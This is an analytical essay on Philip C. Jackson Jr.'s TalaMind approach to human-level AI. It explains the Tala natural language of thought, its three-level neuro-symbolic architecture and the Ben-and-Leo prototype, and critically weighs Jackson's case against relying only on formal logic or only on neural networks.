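# Philip C. Jackson Jr. on joining natural-language reasoning to deep learning

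## What Jackson proposes: a system that thinks in English

TalaMind is a research approach to human-level artificial intelligence, meaning AI with the general abilities of human intelligence. Philip C. Jackson Jr. introduced it in his 2014 doctoral thesis. Its central idea is that an AI system should think in an internal language based on the grammar and meanings of a human language such as English, with neural networks working at a lower level and alongside it. Jackson calls this kind of internal language a natural language of thought, and he calls his own version Tala. The complete system would be neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and procedures that operate on those symbols.

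Jackson has long experience in software design and founded a company, TalaMind LLC, to continue his research. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Jackson, 2014), at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, supervised by Harry Bunt and Walter Daelemans. Dover Publications published a book with the same title (Jackson, 2019), which combines the thesis with later research papers. Jackson also wrote a textbook, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, and announced its third edition in a mailing-list discussion started by Paola Di Maio (2019), *NL, formal logic, machine language, etc*. The third edition adds 70 pages on AI in the 21st century, and several of the new chapters follow the same three levels as TalaMind.

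The rest are conference papers. *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds* (2017) compares TalaMind with other designs for artificial minds, and *On achieving human-level knowledge representation by developing a natural language of thought* (2020) discusses knowledge representation. *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning With A Natural Language of Thought* (2021) discusses how a system might form, choose and drop its own goals, and also briefly summarizes the whole approach.

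### The ideas behind it

In symbolic processing, a program stores explicit symbols and applies rules to them. For example, it can derive that Ben owns land from the statements that Ben is a farmer and that every farmer owns land. Anyone who inspects the program can find each statement and rule.

A neural network is a large set of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training means running examples through the network and making small changes to the strengths until the outputs are correct. What the network has learned is spread across all those strengths, usually with no single entry to look up.

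The third ingredient comes from philosophy. On the language-of-thought view, thinking takes place in an inner language whose parts combine roughly as words do in a sentence. Some philosophers hold that this language, which they call "mentalese", is innate and distinct from any spoken language. Others hold that an English speaker thinks in English. TalaMind resembles the second view, but it is an engineering proposal, not a theory of the brain. Jackson argues that designers do not need to know how brains represent goals, because people can put virtually all their reasoning about goals into words, and working with those words may be enough.

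This departs from how symbolic AI has usually treated language. The traditional program takes an English sentence as outside data, translates it into a formal notation such as predicate calculus, reasons in that notation, and translates the result back. In TalaMind the structure of the English sentence is itself the thing the system reasons with. (Jackson's reasons for thinking formal notation too narrow are the subject of the next section.)

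### Three hypotheses

Jackson condenses the approach into three hypotheses, and the table of contents of the 2019 book supplies names for them.

1. The intelligence kernel hypothesis: a designer can build an intelligent system as a collection of concepts that create and modify concepts, and so come to behave intelligently in some environment. "Concept" is a broad word here and covers facts, goals and procedures alike. Jackson notes that this is essentially what other researchers call "seed AI", a starting system that develops itself further.
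2. The natural language mentalese hypothesis: the system can express those concepts in an open, extensible language that represents meaning largely through the syntax of a particular natural language, such as English.
3. The multiple levels of mentality hypothesis: methods from cognitive linguistics, which studies language as part of thinking in general, can serve at several levels of representation. Examples are mental spaces (the temporary packet of ideas a listener sets up to follow a phrase like "if I were you") and conceptual blends, which merge two such packets into something new.

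The two hypotheses are separable. Someone could accept the kernel idea but prefer a logical notation, or accept an English-like notation but doubt that any kernel can bootstrap itself. The second hypothesis is the distinctive one, and Jackson says very few research projects have aimed at it directly. But the proposal also depends heavily on the first, because a system could represent all its thoughts in good English and still never form a new one.

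### What would count as human-level

Jackson does not want to define human-level intelligence by the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. That test looks for AI *identical* to humans, whereas Jackson thinks AI that is human-like and understandable may be enough. His alternative is to list abilities that humans have and no AI system yet has, and then to examine a system's internal design, as well as its behaviour, to see whether it could support them. He calls these abilities the higher-level mentalities:

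- natural language understanding
- self-development and higher-level learning, which includes inventing explanations, testing predictions and working out new ways of thinking
- metacognition and multi-level reasoning (metacognition is thinking about thinking; the reasoning ranges from deduction to analogy)
- imagination
- self-awareness, or "artificial consciousness"
- sociality, emotions and values
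- visualization and spatial-temporal reasoning
- curiosity, self-programming and theory of mind, the last being the ability to treat others as having beliefs and desires of their own
- creativity and originality
- generality, effectiveness and efficiency

Language understanding matters most in this list because it supports many of the others. Jackson describes curiosity, for example, as the ability to ask relevant questions and understand the answers. The answer to a "how" question is a procedure, which the system must be able to represent, think about and ideally carry out. The answer to a "why" question is a cause or an intention, so the system must be able to reason about physical events and people's goals.

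Jackson adapts his conditions for consciousness from the researchers Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton. The system should observe its environment, itself in relation to that environment, its own thoughts, time, hypothetical situations, and the fact that it is observing. Jackson does not claim that a machine meeting these conditions would have subjective experience.

The definition is awkwardly tied to its date, since an ability belongs on the list partly because AI lacked it when Jackson wrote. In 2021 he could write that no single system combined all the listed abilities robustly at human level, but a reader today would need to check that claim again for each ability.

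### Three levels

The architecture has three levels, and all of them hold concepts, in different forms.

The top level, called the linguistic level, holds thoughts as sentences. It contains the Tala language, the processes that work on Tala expressions, and a "conceptual framework" where the system keeps those expressions (its current goals, picture of reality, and hypothetical scenarios).

Below the linguistic level, the archetype level represents categories. Jackson mentions several possible methods, including conceptual spaces, in which a category is a region and the dimensions are features such as size or colour, and radial categories, which have a central example and variants that extend from it. The associative level contains deep neural networks and Bayesian processing, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. This level would typically connect the system to the world. Jackson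 places perception here, and decisions made at the linguistic level become physical actions at the boundary with this level.

As an illustration, suppose a robot of this design sees a sack of grain. A neural network at the associative level would process the camera image. The archetype level might represent the category of grain as a region in a space of features, and the image would fall inside or outside that region. The linguistic level would then hold a sentence-like thought, such as "this grain is too hard to eat", in which the word "grain" refers to the category at the archetype level.

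Jackson took the levels from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, whose 1995 paper on inductive inference distinguished linguistic, conceptual and subconceptual ways of describing observations. Jackson writes that TalaMind "adapts (rather than adopts)" them. He renamed the middle level to avoid suggesting that concepts exist only there. He made a larger change to the top level, where he put Tala and the processes that operate on it. Gärdenfors had discussed descriptions in formal languages at that level.

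TalaMind does not prescribe any particular method at the archetype or associative level. Neural networks may also operate at the upper two levels, and the linguistic level may use predicate calculus or other formal languages in addition to Tala. Jackson therefore describes TalaMind as a broad class of architectures. This openness makes the proposal easy to combine with other people's work but hard to test. If a TalaMind system with one kind of neural network failed, that would be evidence against the choice of network but hardly any against TalaMind. Jackson's firm commitments are nearly all about the linguistic level.

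### What a thought looks like in Tala

Here is the thought "I want to examine grain" as Jackson writes it in Tala, laid out with standard brackets. The notes after the semicolons are not part of Tala.

```
(want (wusage verb)          ; the main verb
  (subj ?self)               ; who does the wanting
  (obj                       ; what the wanting is for:
    (examine (wusage verb)   ; a second, nested clause
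      (subj ?self)           ; who does the examining
      (obj                   ; what gets examined
        (grain (wusage noun))))))
```

Each word opens a bracket that contains whatever depends on that word. The `wusage` entry gives the word's part of speech, and `subj` and `obj` mark the grammatical subject and object. `?self` is a variable for the agent having the thought. The program substitutes the agent's name when it displays the thought to a human. There is no infinitive, so a literal reading would be something like "I want: I examine grain."

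The object of "want" is a complete clause, which could itself contain another "want". This nesting lets the notation express Ben wanting Leo to want something. Goals need no special notation, because in the prototype a goal is a Tala structure whose verb is "want".

The system builds and processes such a tree directly, without having to turn it into a line of text. The tree can carry information that written English leaves out, because a Tala expression can include pointers to the intended sense of a word and to the specific thing the word refers to. An agent thinking about a river bank doesn't have to work out whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution, though it still has to when it hears someone else use the word.

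Jackson wants Tala to represent whatever people say, including metaphors, idioms and bad grammar, so it leaves parts of speech optional. This makes it different from a "controlled" language, which is a trimmed-down English with fixed rules. Its grammar starts from the linguist Richard Hudson's dependency syntax, which describes a sentence through links between words. In the mailing-list discussion, Jackson said that other grammars, and languages other than English, would also work. Tala currently exists as a design with fairly wide coverage. A comprehensive Tala syntax for English would take a large effort, possibly by several researchers, and a full lexicon would need many thousands of word senses.

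A system can also build a well-formed tree for a sentence without understanding it. Jackson gives the example of a system with the goal that John should be happy. The system can store and manipulate that sentence, but it understands the goal only as far as it understands human happiness. Jackson correctly points out that every AI system has this problem. Still, choosing English as the internal language does not by itself supply the meanings.

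### Thoughts that run

Besides storing thoughts, the system can act through executable concepts, which are Tala expressions describing processes that it can carry out, inspect and modify. An executable concept can contain steps, conditions and repetitions, and its steps can add concepts to the framework or delete them.

One rule in the prototype begins "If someone gives me X And I want to examine X", and its action is to examine X. Suppose an agent has the goal shown above and another agent gives it some grain. The program compares the rule with the agent's perceptions and goals, finds that both conditions hold with X standing for grain, and has the agent examine the grain. When the program detects that the goal is satisfied, it deletes the goal.

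Ordinary rule-based programs do this too, but Jackson's rules are themselves Tala expressions, so one executable concept can create or rewrite another. He intends the kernel of the first hypothesis to develop itself this way. He contrasts this with the Standard Model of the Mind, a proposed common framework based on three established cognitive architectures (ACT-R, Soar and Sigma). In that model, the memory that holds procedures has no direct access to itself, so procedures cannot directly modify procedures. But Jackson reports a comment from Paul Rosenbloom, one of the model's originators, that Soar and ACT-R may already have managed self-programming indirectly, by reasoning about a description of a procedure and then creating the procedure to match.

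### The prototype: Ben, Leo and the bread

For his thesis, Jackson built a demonstration program in which two agents, Ben and Leo, interact in a simulated world. Each has its own conceptual framework and processes, and they communicate by exchanging Tala structures. A routine called FlatEnglish prints what happens as English sentences, so a run reads like a short story.

In the "discovery of bread" story, Leo has grain and wants Ben to make it edible. Ben wants to know whether people can eat grain, and asks Leo for some to experiment on. He then follows rules for forming analogies. Under one rule, if X resembles an edible Y, Ben imagines an analogy from Y to X with food in mind. Under another, if something must be removed from X before people can eat it, he imagines an analogy about how to remove it. Ben eventually has a process for making bread, and then reasons about how to change it. Jackson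 offers this reasoning as groundwork for self-programming.

The "farmer's dilemma" story illustrates imagination and theory of mind. Ben and Leo each work through hypothetical situations, in which each simulates what the other may think and do. Jackson calls this nested conceptual simulation. An agent runs a scenario inside its own framework, includes in it a model of the other agent's beliefs and goals, and can branch the scenario depending on the other agent's choices. The prototype also simulates a kind of self-talk, in which subagents within one agent pass Tala expressions to one another.

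How much did the program discover? Jackson is direct about this: "All of the concepts in the simulation are predefined." The list of starting sentences for the bread story shows what that means in practice. One rule fires if Ben thinks people might prefer eating something thick and soft over something flat, and it tells Ben to wonder how to make the thick, soft version. The list even includes the goal of making thick, soft bread. So the idea that bread could be improved, and the direction of the improvement, were there before the story started. (Jackson does note that the logic behind the food analogy is more general than its wording, and would cover other actions besides eating.)

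The prototype shows that a program can store goals, hypotheses and procedures in one English-like notation, match them against each other, and represent a change to a procedure in that same notation. It does not show that such a program could find a concept nobody had given it, or that the method would work with thousands of word senses instead of a few dozen sentences.

The prototype also lacks the neural side of the design. Jackson left the integration of neural networks to "ongoing and future research", and Ben and Leo perceive a simulated environment. The thesis put common-sense knowledge and spatial reasoning outside its scope. Jackson described the prototype as "far from being ready for real-world applications" and wrote that much work remained before a functioning TalaMind system could program itself.

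No later implementation appears to exist. In 2021, seven years after the thesis, Jackson still used the bread story as the worked example and left all studies comparing Tala agents with humans or other AI systems to future work.

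## Why English and not formal logic

A traditional symbolic program that reads "Leo wants to buy a cow" treats the sentence as external data and translates it into logic. In a TalaMind system, the structured sentence would itself be the thought. Jackson uses these English-based structures to represent thoughts, to describe how to process them (at least at a high level), and to help the system interpret and produce English. The system can also use other symbolic languages at a lower level, for instance to match one structure against another.

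Some research projects, such as Abstract Meaning Representation, already attach structured descriptions of meaning to English sentences. Jackson also wants the system to keep the annotated sentences and think with them. He discusses related projects in *On achieving human-level knowledge representation by developing a natural language of thought*, a paper for the BICA (Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures) conference series that appeared in print in 2021.

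*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) traces the comparison between thought and natural language back to William of Ockham in 1323. It also describes a view associated with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that the inner language is a natural language a person has learned and internalized. AI researchers mostly chose logic or something simpler, and Jackson complains that they did so by assumption. He sees no valid theoretical reason why a system couldn't think in English. He may be right, but that would only show that it's possible.

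### The argument from expressiveness

Jackson's positive case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human-level AI must be able to understand the full range of thoughts that people can express in a language like English.
2. English can express those thoughts.
3. No existing formal logic can.
4. So a system that relied only on formal logic would be greatly handicapped.

Jackson argues that any logical formula can in principle be put into English, if clumsily, because a formal logic takes certain English words and phrases, such as "and", "not" and "every", and gives each a standardized meaning. He says translation from English into logic often fails, for example with thoughts about what other people think, thoughts about irrational or self-contradictory situations, and emotions. He also cites the computer scientist John Sowa's point that English lets people communicate without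 being precise about everything at once.

Sowa similarly concludes in *The role of logic and ontology in language and reasoning* that formal logics are too inflexible to be the foundation for language, and that logic is an abstraction from language.

### One sentence, two formulas

The cow shows what it means to leave something imprecise. "Leo wants to buy a cow" has two readings, and a logician would write them differently. (`∃x` means "there is some x such that", and `∧` means "and".)

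```
A particular cow:  ∃x ( Cow(x) ∧ Wants(Leo, Buy(Leo, x)) )
Any cow:           Wants(Leo, ∃x ( Cow(x) ∧ Buy(Leo, x) ))
```

In the first formula, there is a certain cow, say Daisy, and Leo wants to buy Daisy. In the second, Leo wants to buy some cow or other and may have no particular one in mind. The formulas differ only in whether "there is some x" falls outside or inside the scope of "wants".

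An English-based structure doesn't have to settle this. Here is the same thought in the style of Jackson's notation (the example is constructed, and `det`, for the determiner "a", is an illustrative label):

```
(want (wusage verb)
  (subj Leo)
  (obj
    (buy (wusage verb)
      (subj Leo)
      (obj
        (cow (wusage noun)
          (det a))))))
```

The tree doesn't specify whether "a cow" refers to Daisy. If the system later gets this information, it can add a pointer from "cow" to the individual animal, or a note that "a cow" can mean any cow. Jackson calls leaving such details open "underspecification" and counts support for it among Tala's advantages.

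How much can a system do before it finds out? Some conclusions are safe on either reading, and others are not:

| Conclusion | If Leo wants a particular cow | If any cow will do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to buy a cow | Follows | Follows |
| At least one cow exists | Follows | Does not follow |
| Buying any cow at all would give Leo what he wants | Does not follow | Follows |

The last row matters in practice because Jackson's prototype deletes a goal once the program detects that the agent has satisfied it. If Ben sells Leo a cow other than Daisy, whether to delete Leo's goal depends on the choice that the tree left open. The English-based structure lets a system postpone that choice, which is useful when Ben has only overheard Leo, but somebody eventually has to make it.

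Formal notations can postpone it too. Computational linguists have developed representations that store a formula in pieces, with a rule about how the pieces may fit together. For the cow, the pieces would be these, where each box is a gap for another piece:

```
A:  ∃x ( Cow(x) ∧ □ )
B:  Wants(Leo, □)
C:  Buy(Leo, x)
Rule: C goes innermost. A and B may go in either order.
```

Putting A outside B gives the reading with a particular cow, and the reverse order gives the reading with any cow. The representation is fully formal and leaves both readings open.

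Researchers have also analyzed harder sentences formally. Kubota, Mineshima and colleagues work on "Every boy loves, and every girl detests, some saxophonist". This can mean that all the boys love and all the girls detest the same saxophonist, or that each child may love or detest a different one. It cannot mean that the boys share a saxophonist while the girls each have their own. Their account uses a proof-based theory of meaning to explain why the two halves must match. A Tala system would need a rule with the same effect, because a tree that merely leaves "some saxophonist" open in both halves would also permit the mixed reading.

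The cow example is a good argument against translating every sentence directly into a finished formula, but a much weaker one against formal languages in general.

### Reasoning on the sentence itself

Jackson also holds that a system can reason directly with English syntax. A simple case is the inference "every dog barks, so every poodle barks." In predicate calculus, the program would turn each sentence into a formula with variables, add the fact that all poodles are dogs, and derive the conclusion. If it works on the English sentence instead, it needs only a rule that a narrower term may replace a broader one in the noun position after "every". "Poodle" is narrower than "dog", so the program can replace "dog" with "poodle".

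To see that the rule is sound, let P, D and B be the sets of poodles, dogs and barking things. "Every dog barks" means D ⊆ B (every member of D is also in B), and since P ⊆ D, it follows that P ⊆ B.

A word's position in a sentence determines whether we can replace it with a broader or a narrower word and still have a valid inference. After "every dog", the verb can be broadened, so "every dog barks" implies "every dog makes a noise". With "some", the noun can be broadened too, so "some poodle barks" implies "some dog barks", but "some dog barks" does not imply "some poodle barks".

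Researchers call this natural logic, and Jackson reviews it in his book. But it doesn't clearly belong on the English side of the argument. In *An Analytic Tableau System for Natural Logic*, Muskens builds a proof system for it whose expressions are terms of the typed lambda calculus, a formal language for functions. Muskens says these terms can "go proxy for linguistic forms". They closely resemble English sentences but are completely formal.

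The poodle inference also relies on an unusually regular kind of English sentence. *Controlled Natural Languages For Representing Ontology* (Sowa, 2011) describes the subset of Greek that Aristotle used for syllogisms as the first controlled language, and "every dog barks" is the kind of sentence Aristotle had in mind. Jackson insists that Tala is not a controlled language, so it also has to handle sentences where simple rules fail. "Leo believes that every dog barks" does not imply "Leo believes that every poodle barks", since Leo might not know that poodles are dogs. Someone has to tell the program not to apply the substitution rule after "believes".

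### How far the premises hold

Jackson's claim that a human-level AI must understand whatever people can express nearly follows from his definition, which includes language understanding among the higher-level mentalities. The claim is too strong as worded, because no single person understands everything that English can express (few readers can follow a paper on algebraic topology). A weaker version would serve him just as well, because ordinary people often talk about muddled beliefs and mixed feelings, and a system that couldn't follow them would fall short of human level.

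English can express these thoughts almost by definition. Jackson makes the same point about goals: it is a tautology that English can express whatever researchers can discuss in English. But listeners have to fill in a great deal. Sowa explains why in *A Dynamic Theory of Ontology*. Infants can learn a natural language, so its vocabulary is finite. Adults can express any thought in it, so it must be endlessly extensible. Phrases have to be short because breath and memory are limited. Most words will therefore have an open-ended number of senses. Sowa regards the resulting ambiguity as a strength of language, not a defect. If this is right, the expressive power Jackson wants lies partly in the listener's interpretation, which a machine does not gain by storing the sentence.

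The argument rests mainly on the claim about logic, and whether that claim is true depends on which logic is meant. It is clearly true of plain predicate calculus, which can't even express "most cows are brown" using only the predicates "cow" and "brown". Strictly speaking, the two cow formulas above already go beyond predicate calculus, because they apply "wants" to a whole statement, and in predicate calculus a predicate applies only to things. Jackson knows that logicians have extended the system, and he means his claim to cover those extensions too. Higher-order logics can define "most", and modal logics handle wanting and believing. Nonmonotonic logics let a reasoner conclude that a bird can fly and then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin.

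Self-contradictory beliefs, one of Jackson's favourite cases, are less of an obstacle than they look. In standard logic anything at all follows from a contradiction, so a program that *held* contradictory beliefs would be in trouble. A program that merely represents Leo's contradictory beliefs would not be:

```
Believes(Leo, P) ∧ Believes(Leo, not-P)
```

This formula describes a confused farmer and is consistent. A problem arises only if the logic also assumes that people believe everything their beliefs imply, and a designer can leave that assumption out.

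Logicians have formal treatments for many of the individual phenomena that Jackson mentions, but nobody has produced a single formal logic that covers them all. Jackson's premise therefore looks true of existing logics. It doesn't show that a single logic for all of these phenomena is impossible, and Tala is unfinished too.

The most serious problem for the argument seems to be that expressing a thought is different from having rules to reason with it. A logical program could store any English sentence by putting it in quotation marks, as in `Said(Leo, "I want to have my cake and eat it too")`. Nobody would call that understanding, so merely storing a sentence in Tala can't count as understanding either.

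Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that a fixed set of rules in predicate calculus can derive everything that follows from a given set of statements. No one has a comparable set for English. Jackson gives examples of thoughts that a full TalaMind system could represent and reason about. One distinguishes what a person wants, hopes for, needs as a minimum and may end up getting. Another is "X wants to have his cake and eat it, too". A parser could turn either sentence into a tree today, but acting sensibly on them takes rules about how needs outrank hopes, and the knowledge that the second is a figure of speech. Jackson points out that the processes in a TalaMind system could in principle carry out any computation. The same is true of any general programming language, so this doesn't help anyone work out which rules to write.

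English also means more work for the rule-writer, because it has many ways to say the same thing. A rule that begins "If someone gives me X" won't match "I got some grain from Leo" unless another rule connects the two. Translating both sentences into one standard formula takes effort, but the program then needs only one rule.

Jackson concedes that representing syntax "is not the same as understanding semantics", though he intends Tala to use the meanings of words as well as their grammar. Because he grants that the system can store a sentence without understanding it, the expressiveness of English shows only that English could represent the thoughts.

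### Objections to an inner English

Jackson's 2019 book addresses several objections, including that English is too ambiguous for exact thought because its words have many senses. (His BICA paper *Understanding understanding and ambiguity in natural language*, published in 2020, is also on this subject.) Jackson replies that Tala can include pointers to word senses and referents, so the system only has to disambiguate other people's words. This works well for "bank" or for Daisy, but less well when the concept itself is vague. No pointer will settle exactly when a person counts as happy, because there may be no exact answer.

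The circularity objection is that explaining the meaning of English in more English is circular. A related worry is that if thinking in a language means understanding it, the system needs another inner language in which to understand the first, and so on forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* has a section on regress objections of this kind. TalaMind's design includes an answer to each objection. The regress stops because a program runs the Tala expressions mechanically, much as a processor runs machine code, without first having to understand them. The circularity ends if words connect to something other than words, and in TalaMind the word "grain" can connect to a category at the archetype level and, through that category, to camera images. The prototype had no such connection to real perception, so this second answer is still a plan.

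Another objection is that thought is perceptual, not linguistic. There is strong evidence that *some* thought needs no language. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) cites infants and animals, who model the world and pursue goals without words. Adults seem to think without words too. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) reports a case from research on inner experience in which a woman called Abigail, with no words or pictures in her mind, wonders whether a friend will be driving his car or his pickup truck. The paper proposes an inner language called "Brainish", much richer than English, which carries inner speech, images and sensations.

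Jackson can accept most of this, because TalaMind has two lower levels for categories and perception, and he is not offering a theory of the brain. He also suggests that even the reasoning about goals that people convey by gestures or diagrams could arguably be put into words. This is doubtful for reasoning about other things. It is hard, for example, to describe how to tie a shoelace without using your hands. Since Jackson's thesis left spatial reasoning for later, it remains open how much reasoning the lower levels would have to handle.

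*From Word Models to World Models* also shows that researchers still pursue the translation approach. It proposes that understanding language means translating sentences into a "probabilistic language of thought", a medium for reasoning about the world under uncertainty. English is again external data, although the internal formal language is far more flexible than predicate calculus.

### McCarthy's preference for logic

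John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was the most prominent advocate of logic as a machine's inner language. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (2007) sketched a "logical robot child" that would start life with built-in knowledge, for example that the world contains lasting, movable objects. A 2008 paper with the same title argued that a language of thought should be based on mathematical logic rather than natural language. Jackson replies partly by quoting McCarthy's 1955 proposal to develop a formal language that corresponds to English, in which short English expressions have short counterparts. Jackson presents Tala as that language and adds that it supports reasoning both in mathematical contexts and about muddled people.

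McCarthy and Jackson were closer than this suggests. In a set of slides, McCarthy wrote that mathematical logic covers all guaranteed correct reasoning but not all good reasoning, so it needs extending. In a working note, *what has natural language got* (1984), he accepted that natural language and human thought have greater power than logical languages. He suggested that the advantage lies in "ambiguity tolerance", meaning that people can use a concept successfully even if it turns out to be ill-defined on closer inspection. McCarthy wanted to extend logic until it could tolerate ambiguity, whereas Jackson wants to start with natural language, which already does, and add precision where a task needs it.

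Formal languages have done very well in mathematics, where precision matters most. Mathematicians and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs in languages such as Lean. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and no such checker exists for unrestricted English.

This doesn't contradict Jackson, who allows additional symbolic languages for mathematics, physics, chemistry and similar domains, but it does limit what he can claim for English. Formal verification is limited too, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant by their English one. A system or person that understands both languages still has to compare the two.

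### Drexler's alternative: go beyond English

Even if Jackson's argument succeeds, it shows only that logic *alone* is a handicap. It doesn't show that machines should reason in English, because their inner language could be neither English nor logic. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposes such a language. Drexler agrees with Jackson that machines need something language-like, and he wants them to be "fully literate", able to learn by reading and to write things worth keeping. But he thinks English is the wrong medium for their internal use.

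In the abstract of the full report, *QNRs*, Drexler complains that English has an impoverished syntax and a "nondifferentiable" vocabulary. Words are nondifferentiable because they can't be adjusted by small amounts, which is how a neural network learns. The word "cow" can only be kept or replaced with another word, such as "heifer". Drexler would replace each word with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, which can shift by tiny amounts. He would also replace sentence structure with a graph, a network of nodes and links that can connect in ways a sentence can't. He calls the results quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs, and expects them to support both formal and informal reasoning.

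Jackson's and Drexler's designs are fairly similar on paper. A Tala tree is a kind of graph, and its pointers can lead from a word to a category at the archetype level, which could well be a list of numbers. But Tala keeps the word "cow" in the structure, where a person can read it, whereas a QNR carries the meaning in numbers that a person would need translated. QNRs suit neural networks better and may draw distinctions for which English has no word. Tala lets people write thoughts and rules by hand, as Jackson did for Ben and Leo, though writing them by hand is also why the prototype had so little knowledge.

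Neither proposal includes an experiment comparing the two. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) describes a relevant thought experiment. Two AI systems develop an efficient private language while working together, then have to switch to one that humans can understand. If their performance drops, according to the paper, their best thinking was never language-like. That conclusion seems premature. The systems might do worse simply because the new language is unfamiliar, and the medium they use to talk to a partner need not be the one in which either thinks. A drop would still be evidence that using readable English reduces performance. Jackson might accept that, since he wants human-level AI that people can understand, even if some other inner language would be faster.

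## Why neural networks should not work alone

Jackson objects less strongly to neural networks than to formal logic. There are three claims someone might make for networks:

1. They could reach human-level AI in principle.
2. They could do so feasibly, with computers and data that people can actually get.
3. They would be the best way to do it.

Jackson accepts the first claim and doubts the other two. He made his argument in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not discuss large language models in it.

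Jackson accepts the first claim because a large enough network with enough memory can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. If human intelligence is a kind of computation, some network could therefore perform it. But Jackson points out that the same argument applies to purely symbolic programs, and he describes TalaMind's own processes as computationally universal too. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer either approach. It also shows only that a suitable network exists, and training might not find it.

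### The size of the brain

Jackson's doubts about feasibility start with the brain's size and complexity. It has about 90 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and biological neurons are much more complex than the units in an ordinary artificial network. He thinks computers may not be able to simulate that many real neurons adequately, perhaps not even in this century.

That is a reasonable worry about simulating a brain. Storing just one 16-bit number per connection would take 200 terabytes, and a realistic model of a connection would need much more than one number. But the argument counts against neural networks in general only if a network has to imitate biological neurons closely to match what they do. Jackson doesn't defend this premise, and it fits badly with the rest of his approach. He holds that designers don't need to know how brains represent goals, and that human-level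 AI need not be identical to humans. A network designer could likewise argue that a network doesn't need to copy biological neurons closely.

Large language models are a counterexample, since they were built without simulating a brain. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) credit recent progress to larger networks, more data, better training and new architectures, especially the transformer. In a transformer, information at one position in a text can direct the network to information at another, much as a conventional program looks up an item in memory. The largest networks have trillions of adjustable connections, well short of the brain's 100 trillion, and their units remain simple.

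This removes Jackson's main reason for doubting the second claim, but it doesn't establish the claim, because something else could still keep networks from reaching human level.

### How children learn

Jackson also observes that a child's intelligence develops differently from a conventional network's, because a child learns by talking and interacting with other people. This observation has held up better. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that human learners need about 10 million to 100 million words, while language models learn from trillions. That is at least 10,000 times as many. Language models trained on human-sized amounts of text produce much less impressive results.

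Griffiths and colleagues explain the gap through inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one solution over another. Suppose someone says that the string `1,2 -> 3` is valid and asks for another valid string. One learner might answer `3,4 -> 5`, continuing along the number line. Another might answer `3,4 -> 3`, ending in "3" as the example does. Both answers fit the evidence, so which one a learner gives depends on its biases. People start life with useful biases, such as a tendency to track objects and look for causes, whereas a new network must learn most of its biases from data.

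Once its slow and expensive training is over, though, a language model can often pick up a new task quickly, from a few examples in its input. Researchers can encourage this directly through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems and so gets better at learning the next one.

The data gap affects feasibility only if developers run out of data or money. It matters more in deciding which approach is best, especially in fields where data are scarce. Belle and Marcus (2026) make this point in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* and add that networks do not easily take in experts' existing knowledge. In Tala, an expert could write such knowledge as a sentence. But Ben and Leo didn't learn like children either, because Jackson gave them all their concepts in advance. The data gap is a good reason to want a system that learns better, but Jackson has not yet built one.

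### What each side is for

Jackson's other practical reason is that a system can use different methods for tasks that don't need a network. For example, a processor can multiply two long numbers exactly in a tiny fraction of a second, so there is little point in training a network to do it less reliably.

Jackson proposes a hybrid in which symbolic processing would represent sentences, contexts and networks of related concepts, and would reason and learn with them. Neural networks would learn and recognize complex patterns and behaviours that are hard to define in symbols.

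Belle and Marcus use a small image to show why the neural half is necessary. A 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image has 256 pixels, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷, too many for anyone to list the ones that show grain. A network can learn to recognize grain from examples, and the symbolic side can then reason about whether Leo should eat it.

The symbolic half's role in the division looks less secure than it did in 2021. It was supposed to handle sentences, and neural networks have since become very good at that.

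The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that traditional neural networks lacked systematic compositionality, the ability to recombine known parts freely. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic program has this ability by design because it can put either noun in either position, but a network might learn one sentence and fail on the other.

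Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks largely meet this challenge, if researchers judge them by the same standards as people. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. In one analysis, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, also had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Language models' novel text is generally grammatical, so these new structures weren't mostly mistakes.

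A misspelling or a change of capitalization can still alter a language model's response in unexpected ways, and the new sentences a model writes can be fluent but false. Both people and language models judge the logical validity of an argument less well when their knowledge of the world interferes.

Griffiths and colleagues still see a use for symbols. They point out that networks acquired these abilities from data that symbolic systems produced, including human language and computer code. They think symbolic systems help describe the problem a mind has to solve, and that a neural network may be how the mind solves it. Jackson could agree that language is central to intelligence, but if a network can learn to handle language so well, he needs a further reason to add a separate symbolic level made of English.

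### Networks with exact tools

Belle and Marcus give such a reason for using symbols in general. A neural network computes probabilities over possible outputs, and that process does not rule out outputs that break a constraint. A network that draws up railway timetables may usually avoid putting two trains on the same stretch of track at once, but a separate program can check every timetable and reject any with a conflict.

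Adding symbols doesn't automatically give this kind of guarantee. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a trained network may still break a rule that developers built into its training. They also cite evidence that a network can learn a different concept from the one its designers intended. This could happen in TalaMind. If every training picture of grain showed it in a sack, the network might learn to apply the word "grain" to sacks. If it then labeled a sack of nails as grain, the linguistic level could plan how to cook the nails without making any error in its reasoning.

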